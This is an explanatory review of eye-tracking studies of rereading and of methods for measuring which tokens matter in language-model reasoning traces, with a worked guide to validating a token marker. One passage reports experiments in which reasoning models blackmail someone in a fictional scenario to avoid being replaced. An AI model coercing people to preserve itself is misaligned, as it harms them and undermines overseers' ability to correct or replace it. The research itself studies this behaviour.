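Researchers first tried to test these explanations by tracking where readers looked. Sturt and Kwon describe a 2008 study by Mitchell and colleagues that used garden-path sentences. One begins "While those men hunted the moose", describes the animal in a few words and then continues "hurried into the woods". Readers at first take the moose to be what the men hunted, then discover their mistake at "hurried". Their backward fixations then tended to cluster on "hunted the moose", even when the phrase stood in a different part of the sentence. Extra time alone would not explain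 this pattern. However, the first jump back usually landed on the words just before "hurried", which suggests that readers did not go straight to the source of the problem.

A reader who misses a word may still have been aiming for it. In a study by Friede, Vorstius and colleagues (2026), reported in *Regressive Saccades During Reading*, students read a sentence, saw one of its words repeated at the right of the screen and had to look back at the original to check its spelling. They knew which word they wanted, but they needed more jumps and more time to find it when it was far away. They often looked at the middle of the line first, apparently because they did not remember where the word was. Readers also sometimes look back at places where text has disappeared from the screen. Inhoff and colleagues note that these readers may only need time, but that looking at a word's old location may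 also help them remember it.

The experiment with hidden three-letter words tests the landing-error explanation. Under that explanation, readers who skipped random letters should have gone back more often than readers who skipped a visible word, because the random letters kept them from recognizing the word they skipped. Readers went back equally often in both cases, and after skipping random letters they moved forward about three times as often as they moved back. Readers evidently don't correct such errors routinely.

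Some short jumps back may still be corrections of eye position. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes delayed the appearance of the word after the skipped one by 50 milliseconds. Before jumping back, readers fixated on that word less than 4 milliseconds longer with the delay than without it. They seem to have decided to go back without waiting to read it, which fits a correction of position better than a response to meaning. However, there were only 248 such jumps, and Inhoff and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

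### Changing what readers find when they go back

An eye movement from "ridden" back to "house" looks the same in a recording whether the reader wants to check the earlier word or is delaying reading further. The two explanations predict different results only if someone changes the text the reader returns to.

In 2014, Schotter, Tran and Rayner used a trailing mask to prevent rereading. As Sturt and Kwon describe the method, a row of x's replaced each word as soon as the reader's eyes moved forward from it. Readers could still pause, but they answered fewer comprehension questions correctly than people who read normally, so being able to return to the words must help in a way that extra time alone does not.

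This does not show that each regressive eye movement repairs a particular error. Comprehension fell by a similar amount for garden-path and unambiguous sentences, although only the garden-path sentences were likely to cause a misreading that needed repair. Sturt and Kwon point out that the mask could also do harm by preventing readers from going back for a word they skipped by accident. The result is also an average over all the occasions when readers would have gone back, so masking would lower the comprehension score even if only one return in ten fixed a misunderstanding and the other nine did nothing.

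Booth and Weger changed one word in the earlier text, such as "driver" to "dancer", while readers' eyes were moving back. Readers then chose between the meanings of the original word, its replacement and a word that had never appeared. According to Inhoff and colleagues, those who had not looked at the word again chose the original meaning 70% of the time, while those who had looked at the replacement chose its meaning 68% of the time. The second group had clearly taken in the new word, but the experiment was not designed to make the original sentence difficult, so it can't show whether new information helps readers recover from a problem.

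Sturt and Kwon used a reverse boundary change, in which a word changed during reading so that an implausible sentence made sense. Sixty people read 48 short passages, each in one of three versions. In the passage about John, the earlier word was "horse" throughout, "house" throughout, or "house" until the reader's eyes crossed an invisible boundary just before "ridden", when it changed to "horse". Readers of the third version met the same absurdity as those who saw "house" throughout, but if they looked back, they found a word that made sense of the sentence. The researchers analyzed only trials in which the reader had looked at the earlier word before reaching "ridden".

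| Measure | "Horse" throughout | "House" changed to "horse" | "House" throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on "ridden" | 208 ms | 216 ms | 216 ms |
| Rereading time on the earlier word | 265 ms | 369 ms | 452 ms |
| Go-past time for the next sentence | 1,511 ms | 1,573 ms | 1,938 ms |
| Share of first exits from the next sentence that went backward | 31% | 38% | 50% |

The first fixation on "ridden" was equally long in both versions that began with "house", as expected if the change had not yet had an effect. By the next sentence, "It couldn't run fast any more", readers who had received the change were reading almost normally, while those left with "house" were still having difficulty. The two groups of trials differed only in what the reader would find on looking back, so the improvement must have come from reading the new word rather than from extra time or a corrected landing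 position.

The improvement came late. Sturt and Kwon found no significant benefit in go-past time at "ridden" or over the rest of the first sentence, and they suggest that readers need time to absorb a large change of meaning. A researcher who measured only the word where the trouble began would have concluded that going back didn't help.

The method has drawbacks. When asked afterward, all the participants said they had noticed that words sometimes differed when they looked back, though many thought they had misread them the first time. Noticing this could have led them to read in an unusual way. If so, the effect should have changed as they gained experience with the task, but it stayed about the same size. The sentences were also deliberately absurd, so participants looked back unusually often and with an unusually clear purpose.

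Rereading may help less in other cases. *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* discusses experiments by Christianson and colleagues in which readers of garden-path and similar sentences seemed to reread mostly to confirm the interpretation they already had. Their comprehension remained poor even when they reread.

Readers also often fail to go back when it would help. Inhoff and colleagues describe experiments with sentences such as "The midwife thought that the birch was successful despite the mother's concerns", where "birch" changed to "birth" if the reader returned to it. People returned to misfitting words about twice as often as to fitting ones, but on no more than 32% of trials in any experiment. They returned no more often in the second half of the session, after many chances to learn that returning solved the problem. A regressive eye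 movement is therefore weak evidence that the reader is repairing a misunderstanding, and a reader who doesn't make one may still have misunderstood. Sturt and Kwon's manipulation showed that the words people return to can help them recover, but not which individual jumps helped.

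## Measuring which tokens matter by resampling and intervention

Researchers can intervene on a reasoning trace by resampling it from a chosen point, deleting text, hiding text from later tokens or overwriting the model's internal activations. These methods often identify different parts of the trace as important, partly because "important" has more than one meaning.

### Three senses of importance

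In one trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the model must work out how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. It then calculates that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216, adds the remaining terms and arrives at 19.

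A token or sentence in this trace could be important in three senses:

- *Indecision*: the model could easily have continued differently. In place of sentence 13 it sometimes went on converting single digits to binary.
- *Processing*: much internal work happens here, as it presumably does where the model has to produce the digits of 393,216.
- *Influence on the outcome*: the final answer depends on what happens here. Sentence 13 made the answer 19 much more likely.

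A token can be important in one sense and not in another. The product 393,216 probably takes some processing, but there is little uncertainty about it, because almost any continuation of the plan contains the same number. Uncertainty about the next word also differs from uncertainty about the final answer. A model can put nearly all its probability on one next word while its final answer could still change, or spread probability over several words long after the answer is settled.

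Processing is the hardest of the three to measure because a language model passes every token through the same layers, whereas a human reader can spend longer on a difficult word. In the model that Bogdan and colleagues used, "the" and each digit of 393,216 all go through 48 layers. Attention takes slightly more computation as the text grows, but that depends on a token's position, not its difficulty. A model can spend more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens, but the length of a trace doesn't show which token was hard. Researchers can at best find where the model holds information it needs. They can test influence on the outcome much more directly, so most reference measures are based on that.

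### Forcing an early answer

The simplest reference measure is to interrupt the model after a sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model complete the line. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence, then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the sentence. This shows how much a sentence changes the answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately, so this measure is the closest to indecision about the final answer. Sentences in which the model did calculations scored highest.

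The method underestimates the importance of sentences whose effect comes later. Sentence 13 only states a plan, and a model interrupted there has had no chance to carry it out. The forced answers therefore did not show that this sentence was the turning point of the trace.

Forced answers are better suited to finding out when a model already has its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared them with probes, which are classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's activations, and with a monitor that reads only the text. In two models with more than 100 billion parameters, the probes recovered the answer far earlier than the monitor, especially on easy recall questions. Stopping the model when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on those questions and up to 30% on a harder set, with similar accuracy. The skipped tokens may have had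 high entropy or needed a lot of processing, but they had little influence on the answer.

### Resampling from a point in the trace

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. The researcher generates rollouts from just before a sentence, where the model may write something else, and from just after it, where the sentence is fixed. Bogdan and colleagues compare the two sets of final answers:

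resampling importance = KL(answers from before the sentence ‖ answers from after it)

This measures influence on the outcome, including effects that pass through later sentences. But the divergence doesn't show whether the right answer became more or less likely. If the probability of the right answer starts at 0.5 and there is only one wrong answer, a rise to 0.9 and a fall to 0.1 both give 0.74 bits. The divergence also counts changes among wrong answers. If one wrong answer falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 bits, even though the probability of the right answer stays at 0.5.

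Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid both problems by following a single answer, usually the one the original trace ended with:

advantage = P(answer | text including the step) − P(answer | text before the step)

One of their traces, on a competition geometry problem, contains two similar sentences. "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" left the probability of the final answer unchanged. "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error. Readers could hardly have told from the wording which sentence mattered. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the influential steps, the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the rollouts.

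A step with zero advantage may still be necessary. When the model converts 66666 to decimal, it almost always calculates 6 × 65,536 correctly, so holding that step fixed hardly changes the distribution of answers, but a wrong product could still ruin the result. To test for this, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step with a corrupted one, lets the model rewrite the rest and counts how often a previously successful trace now fails. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41 for the original steps and 0.88 for those left after pruning, which suggests that many of the original steps were dispensable. The score also partly reflects how well the model recovers, because a step scores low if the model corrects the planted error.

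The choice of problem also matters, because resampling can detect influence only while the answer is still uncertain. Du and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode. In 61% of its responses, rollouts from every step were more likely than not to end in the correct answer. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

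In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues introduced a finer version that resamples at every token. For each token of a response by GPT-3.5, they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the final answers by the probabilities of the text that led to them, which gave a distribution of answers at every position. A position where this distribution changes sharply is a forking point.

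In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the model wrote "Mia", its most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Choosing "Robin" instead led to a completely different set of answers.

The researchers separated such changes from brief fluctuations by fitting a statistical model that detects lasting shifts. They analyzed 30 questions from each of seven tasks and found at least one shift in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 43% on a general knowledge test, 27% on grade-school mathematics and none on simulated coin flips. Some forking points were at unremarkable tokens such as an opening parenthesis. Analyzing each response required generating about a million tokens.

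### Alternatives that mean the same

A resampled sentence often paraphrases the original. One alternative at sentence 13 was to "try converting the number to decimal first", which is the same plan as the original. Comparing the original with a paraphrase doesn't show what would happen without the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore removed the near-duplicates. They used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, and kept only the rollouts whose new sentence had a cosine similarity to the original below 0.8, the median in their data. They call the result counterfactual importance:

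counterfactual importance = KL(answers from before the sentence, if the new sentence differs in meaning ‖ answers from after it)

By this measure, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern. The difference from the forced-answer results makes sense because a calculation affects the answer the model can give immediately, while a plan determines which calculations it does later.

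Du and colleagues' results support the finding better for backtracking than for planning. In correct responses, steps expressing uncertainty were among the types most often influential, both with and without the reasoning mode. But in the reasoning mode, calculations also ranked near the top. Du and colleagues used a much smaller model and measured advantage without filtering by meaning, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

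Filtering makes the estimate noisier when most rollouts begin the same way. If 95 of 100 rollouts begin with essentially the same calculation, only five remain for the comparison. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten rollouts.

The filter also checks only the first new sentence, and a model may write the removed idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts. They calculated importance using only the rollouts in which the idea was fully absent. They tested this on four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly even across sentence types. Under the stricter measure, planning sentences had more importance,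 while statements about self-preservation had almost none (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003) and disappeared after one to four attempts.

The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention. A rollout that never returns to a plan may have gone differently for another reason, but the measure counts the whole difference as an effect of the missing plan.

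Macar and colleagues also tested whether researchers can write the replacement themselves. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into traces that led to blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero, as did sentences copied from other traces. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. An edit that the model would not have written can therefore make an important position look unimportant.

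### Blocking attention and deleting text

Resampling 144 sentences 100 times each takes 14,400 rollouts. Two other measures take less compute. They keep the later text as it is and calculate how well the model still predicts it.

Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, so that later tokens could not use information from it. At each later token, they calculated the divergence between the predictions with and without the block, then averaged the logarithm of that divergence over each sentence. This measures one sentence's direct effect on the wording of another, which is narrower than its influence on the final answer.

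They compared these scores with a version of resampling that measures how much an earlier sentence changes the probability that a later one appears in some form. The average rank correlation was 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27), and it was positive in 19 of 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). The researchers regard these correlations as substantial given the noise in resampling and the differences between the methods. The correlations show that the two measures are related, but 0.20 is far too low for one to replace the other.

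The higher figure for nearby sentences fits the main difference between the methods. If sentence 13 leads to a calculation and the calculation leads to a conclusion, resampling counts the conclusion as an effect of sentence 13. Blocking attention to sentence 13 leaves the calculation in the text, so the model can still predict the conclusion from it. Nearby sentences have fewer such intermediate steps between them. Blocking also creates a situation that never arises in normal use, so some of the measured change may come from the block itself.

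In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence or other unit at a time and measure the change in the log probability of every later unit. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of units. They distinguish deletion, which concerns one particular trace, from resampling, which concerns all the traces a model might have written.

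They tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units together and measuring how much less probable the later text became. On grade-school mathematics, deletion scores did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of attention blocking, depending on the model. This comparison favors deletion because the test measures almost the same thing as the deletion scores.

Deletion tends to understate a step's importance because reasoning traces repeat information. If someone deletes the sentence that calculates 393,216, the number still appears a few lines later in "393216+24576=417,792". *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting single steps, or replacing them with filler such as "Let me think...", did little to clarify which steps were important. It attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the other steps.

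### Restoring stored activations

Activation patching intervenes inside the model and comes closest to measuring its processing. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and "Rome" when the question names the Colosseum. A researcher stores the activations from the Paris run, then repeats the Rome run, replacing the activation at one position and layer with its stored counterpart. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation carried enough information to determine it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the reverse test, which replaces an activation in the successful run with a corrupted one to see whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can disagree when two positions hold the same information, because restoring either one may be enough to change the answer, while corrupting only one may have no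 effect.

Patching is simplest when both runs have matching positions. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that reasons in six internal vectors instead of written text. The experiments change one number in the input and restore the original activations one position at a time, which gives a complete map of where the information is. Two written reasoning traces rarely line up, because changing an early word changes the text that follows.

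Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, worked around this by using a model with half a billion parameters and simple arithmetic problems. They ran each problem once with written reasoning and once without. Then they took the output of an attention head at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into the run without reasoning, just after "The answer is". They measured how far this moved the answer distribution towards the one obtained with reasoning.

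The results for single tokens were so noisy that they were averaged by part of speech, and patching heads had a meaningful effect only when sets of them were patched together. Each position took about 30 seconds, so a trace of 4,208 tokens would take about 35 hours, even in a model this small. This form of patching is therefore a slow and unreliable reference for individual tokens. Even a clear result would show only that a position carries useful information, which the model may have computed earlier and copied there.

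### How many forks are noise

Resampling is the most direct test of influence on the outcome, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose rollouts end in a given answer with probability p, and a researcher generates n of them at each of two positions. If nothing changes between the positions, the observed shares will still differ by chance, with a standard error of

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

If the model gives an answer half the time, the standard error of the difference in that answer's frequency between two positions is √(0.5/20) = 0.16 with 20 rollouts at each position and √(0.5/100) = 0.07 with 100.

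An error of 0.07 can produce many false forks across a whole trace. If the true probability stayed at 0.5 across 4,000 positions, there would be no forks, but a test at the usual 5% significance level would still report about 200. The table shows what happens if the researcher instead counts every observed change of at least 0.2 between neighboring positions.

| Rollouts per position | Standard error | False forks among 4,000 positions | Threshold that leaves about one false fork |
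|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | about 1,070 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.10 | about 230 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.07 | about 23 | 0.26 |

False forks are most common when the probability is 0.5 and less common when the answer is nearly settled. But a marker is most useful where the answer is still open. Raising the threshold avoids false forks, but the last column shows that with 100 rollouts per position, a researcher would then miss most real changes smaller than 0.26.

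Real forks are rare, so false ones can outnumber them. In their smallest model, Du and colleagues classified only about 2% of steps as changing the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1 with reasoning mode off, and fewer with it on. At 2%, a trace of 144 steps would contain about three such steps, while testing each step at the 5% significance level would add about seven false ones. Du and colleagues calculate that with 50 rollouts per step, comparing two neighboring steps reliably detects only changes of at least about 0.28. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step.

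They also checked how well the results replicate by splitting the 50 rollouts at each step into two halves, selecting steps with one half and testing them with the other. Only 10% to 36% of the steps flagged by testing each step separately passed again. Even a perfect marker would score poorly against such labels, because most of the forks it seemed to miss would be false positives in the labels.

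They instead pool neighboring steps. If the probability stays level for 25 steps before a jump and 25 steps after it, each side has 1,250 rollouts and the standard error falls to 0.02. An algorithm divides the trace into stretches where the probability is level, and the researchers keep a boundary between stretches only if the jump there very probably exceeds 0.1 and they can locate it at a single step. In the other half of the data, 97% to 99% of the selected steps passed again. In simulations, this method found 73% to 77% of jumps of 0.2, while testing each step separately found 38% to 42%.

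The method's drawback is that it assumes probabilities move in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a gradual rise in probability over five steps, the method attributed it to a single step 81% of the time. Gradual changes were more common in the reasoning mode, where up to 13% of traces showed signs of them.

### Saving rollouts without missing forks

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied this noise in *Forking Fast*, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. With up to 1,000 rollouts per position, the jagged curves from smaller samples became smooth except at a few forking points. The disagreement between independent samples fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts, as the formula above predicts, so halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. Most of the small fluctuations in earlier analyses were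 probably due to chance, not sensitivity to particular tokens.

The researchers then tried to recover the smooth curves from fewer rollouts. Like Du and colleagues, they divided the text at sharp changes and pooled neighboring positions in between, but gave closer positions more weight so that the curve could change gradually. When they sampled at every token, 30 rollouts with smoothing were on average as accurate as about 220 without it. The advantage shrank as the sample grew, and 100 rollouts with smoothing were as accurate as about 160 without it.

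These averages mostly reflect long stretches where the answer distribution barely changes. Near forking points, smoothing helped when the threshold for a fork was a change of 0.1 in the answer distribution, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities). At a threshold of 0.15 the benefit disappeared, and at 0.2 smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data, although only 21 questions had forks that large. The method therefore saves the least near forks, where an accurate reference is most important for testing a marker.

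Another way to save rollouts is to skip positions. With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, the average error near forks was 0.067. It rose to 0.094 at every eighth token and 0.159 at every sixteenth, and then leveled off because the analysis was already missing the forks. Wide spacing also makes it harder to test a marker, because if the answers change between two positions 16 tokens apart, any token in that span could be responsible, and the researcher can't tell whether the marker has picked the right one.

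## Designing a fair test of a marker

Researchers can test a marker against resampling results, but the two can correlate for reasons unrelated to whether the marker works. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to defend the claim that a score reflects such an attribute, a property they called construct validity.

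AI researchers have applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions they use to score language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators intended, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The eight steps below apply the same standards, and the lessons of the reading research, to token markers.

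All eight steps use the same invented example, with made-up numbers. A team proposes the "shift score", the distance between a model's final-layer vector at one token and its vector at the token before. The team believes a large shift marks a point where the reasoning changes direction. It has 100 short traces, each on a different mathematics problem, totaling 30,000 tokens. Its reference measure is the size of the change in the probability of the final answer at each token, estimated from 50 rollouts before the token and 50 after it. The shift score correlates with this measure at 0.30.

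### 1. Write down a prediction that could fail

A prediction is a weak test of a marker if it would probably come true even for a useless one. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from personality testing. On a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Because such tests reverse the scoring of some items, a model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle, so its average looks human.

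Predicting that "wait" and "however" will have high shift scores would be similarly weak, because these words often open a sentence, where many scores rise. The team instead predicts that, on problems it has not yet looked at, adding the shift score to a baseline of simple text properties will explain at least 2 percentage points more of the variance in influence on the outcome. This commits the team to one sense of importance, a comparison and a threshold. The team also has to choose the layer and the distance formula in advance, because trying 48 layers and reporting the best would give it 48 chances to succeed by luck.

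Choosing one sense of importance matters because "important token" is as vague as many of the concepts that benchmarks try to measure. Bean and colleagues judged that 48% of the definitions in the papers they reviewed were contested, giving "harmlessness" as an example. A team that chooses among indecision, processing and influence only after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits them.

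### 2. Measure the reliability of both measures

Noise in either measure hides part of a real relationship. Independent errors cancel out on average in the covariance of two measures, but they still add to the variance of each, as *Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so noise makes it smaller. The attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman, gives the correlation to expect:

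observed correlation = true correlation × √(marker reliability × reference reliability)

The team splits the rollouts at each position into two halves and calculates importance from each half. The two estimates correlate at 0.33, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts into a reliability of 0.5 for the full set. The shift score has a reliability of 0.9. Even if the true correlation between the shift score and importance were 1, the expected correlation would be only √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.30 by 0.67 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.45.

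The formula also shows that extra computation would be better used for more rollouts than for a more reliable shift score. Four times as many rollouts would raise the reliability of the reference to 0.8 and the ceiling to 0.85, whereas a perfectly reliable shift score would raise the ceiling only to 0.71.

The marker can be unreliable even though a model that reads the same text twice normally gives the same score. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) points out that deterministic measures can be unstable because they depend on choices such as how researchers divide the text or word the prompt. The team therefore scored the same traces after two different wordings of each problem and got its figure of 0.9 from the agreement between them. Repeating a run would have been a weaker check because, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains for language models that rate texts, agreement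 between runs supports conclusions only about the same prompt and model.

The corrected figure of 0.45 is a rough estimate. In a simulation from *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. It is safer to report the observed correlation next to its ceiling, and to give any corrected value with a standard error that accounts for uncertainty in the reliabilities, such as the one in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*.

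Measurement error can also make a correlation too large. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that Spearman's correction works only when errors are additive and uncorrelated. The team's reference measure breaks this condition because the size of a change can't be negative. If a token has no effect and the answer has a probability of 0.5, 50 rollouts on each side will show an average change of 0.08. At a probability of 0.98, the average is only 0.02. Any score that tends to be higher early in a trace, when the answer is still uncertain, will correlate with the noise. Splitting the rollouts doesn't reveal the problem, since both halves contain the same bias. One remedy is to multiply the signed change in one half by the signed change in the other, because independent errors average to zero in the product.

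### 3. Build the baseline

The baseline includes every simple property that might explain the correlation. In reading research, these were mainly word length and frequency. For tokens, five properties are a reasonable minimum.

| Property | How it could produce a correlation |
|---|---|
| Position | The answer is more open early in a trace, and many scores drift as the text grows |
| Token type | Words that open a sentence may score highly and also introduce new plans |
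| Frequency | Rare tokens may have unusual vectors and also carry specific content |
| Formatting | Line breaks and formula markers separate one step from the next |
| Surprisal | An unlikely token may change both the vector and the answer |

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that "capabilities" extracted statistically from many benchmark scores are often little more than proxies for model size. A marker could similarly be little more than a proxy for a token's position in a trace. Attention entropy, for example, tends to rise as a token has more earlier tokens to attend to. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, divide the entropy by its largest possible value at each position to remove this effect.

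A marker is worth computing only if it gives researchers new information, which a correlation with importance does not guarantee. This is the reason to control for token type, even though doing so can discount tokens that the shift score correctly identifies as important. If "wait" really does change the course of the reasoning, a word list would still find the same tokens without any access to the model's internals.

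### 4. Measure the held-out gain

The team tests the shift score as reading researchers tested surprisal, by how much it improves predictions of unseen data. It scores the predictions by the share of variance they explain, using a formula that Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, used for brain recordings:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the regression / squared error of always predicting the training average)

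The gain is the R² with the marker minus the R² without it.

All tokens from one trace must go into either the training data or the test data. Neighboring tokens are so alike that a regression trained on tokens 50 and 52 can predict token 51 without having learned anything general. Feghhi and colleagues showed that this kind of leakage can distort results when they predicted brain activity during reading from the layers of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model. Early and late layers predicted best when they assigned sentences to training and test data at random, but middle layers predicted best when they kept each passage whole. In one of their two experiments, the layers' scores under the two methods correlated at −0.93. With random assignment, predictors that encoded only which sentences were close together in a passage did better than GPT2-XL.

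If a study has several traces for each problem, they should stay together too. The team should also compute confidence intervals by resampling whole traces, because 30,000 tokens from 100 traces are far from 30,000 independent observations.

| Baseline | R² without shift score | R² with shift score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Position | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Position and token type | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.008 |
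| All five properties | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.005 |

Adding position and token type to the baseline removes 91% of the shift score's gain. With all five properties in the baseline, the gain is half a percentage point, well short of the two points the team predicted. If errors are normally distributed, this raises the predicted density at a typical token by about 0.3%. Surprisal's gain for gaze duration was also small, at 1 to 4%, but it appeared in all eleven languages.

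Even the remaining half point may not be due to the shift score. A control variable removes a confound completely only if it measures the confound without error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Position is also an imperfect measure of how open the answer still is.

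Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a large sample makes a small leftover correlation statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would find a nonexistent contribution 25% of the time. The team should therefore also check whether a significant gain shrinks when better controls replace crude ones.

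### 5. Compare with nulls

Many researchers will use a marker to select tokens rather than to predict a number. The team therefore takes the 5% of tokens with the highest shift scores in each trace and calculates their share of the trace's total measured importance. To interpret this share, the team needs to compare it with the share for tokens selected without using the marker.

| How the 5% of tokens are chosen | Share of total importance |
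|---|---|
| Highest shift scores | 14% |
| At random | 5% |
| A random contiguous block | 5%, varying more between traces |
| Shift scores shuffled among tokens of the same type in the same tenth of the trace | 12% |
| Highest shift scores from an untrained network | 10% |

Random selection is the minimum baseline for a marker, and it can do surprisingly well. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on a random fifth of the tokens in its responses, and it reached 97.8% of the score it got from training on all of them. Without that baseline, a marker that selected a fifth of the tokens and reached 97% would have looked impressive despite doing no better than random selection.

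A random block of adjacent tokens is a useful comparison when a marker tends to select neighboring tokens. On average, the block captures no more importance than scattered tokens do, but it can cover a whole cluster of important tokens by chance, so a marker's success on a few traces is weaker evidence. Shuffling scores within groups is the strictest comparison here. It preserves the token types and approximate positions that tend to get high shift scores, but removes the information about particular tokens. The shift score beats random selection by nine percentage points, and seven of those points remain after shuffling.

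The untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, and the team runs it on the same traces. If its scores work about as well, the marker reflects the text and the architecture, not anything the model learned. This has happened with other methods. Sühr and colleagues note that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, looked similar for networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, the standard quality scores were similar for trained and untrained models. In the brain study, an untrained GPT2-XL did not improve on predictions from sentence length and position.

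### 6. Check what else the marker agrees with

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a measure should agree with other measures of the same attribute (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other attributes (discriminant validity). A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with a measure of something else. In their example, a 1930s test of social intelligence gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the corresponding subtests of general mental alertness at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47.

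Two measures may also agree because they share a method. To detect this, Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods each. The team measures indecision and influence on the outcome, scoring each from a single pass through the model and, separately, from rollouts. For indecision, the single-pass score is next-token entropy, and the rollout score is how much the sampled next sentences vary in meaning.

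| Pair of measures | Same attribute? | Same method? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift score and resampling importance | yes | no | 0.30 |
| Shift score and variety of next sentences | no | no | 0.48 |
| Shift score and next-token entropy | no | yes | 0.62 |
| Next-token entropy and variety of next sentences | yes | no | 0.55 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the shift score's correlation with importance (0.30) should be higher than its correlation with variety (0.48), and ideally higher than 0.62 as well. Noise in the reference could explain part of the shortfall, so the team corrects for reliability. If the variety measure has a reliability of 0.8, the correlations become 0.45 with importance and 0.57 with variety. The correlation with variety is still higher, so the shift score seems to measure indecision more than influence.

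Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar mismatches when they collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues also found that whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format predicted their agreement better than whether they addressed the same concept.

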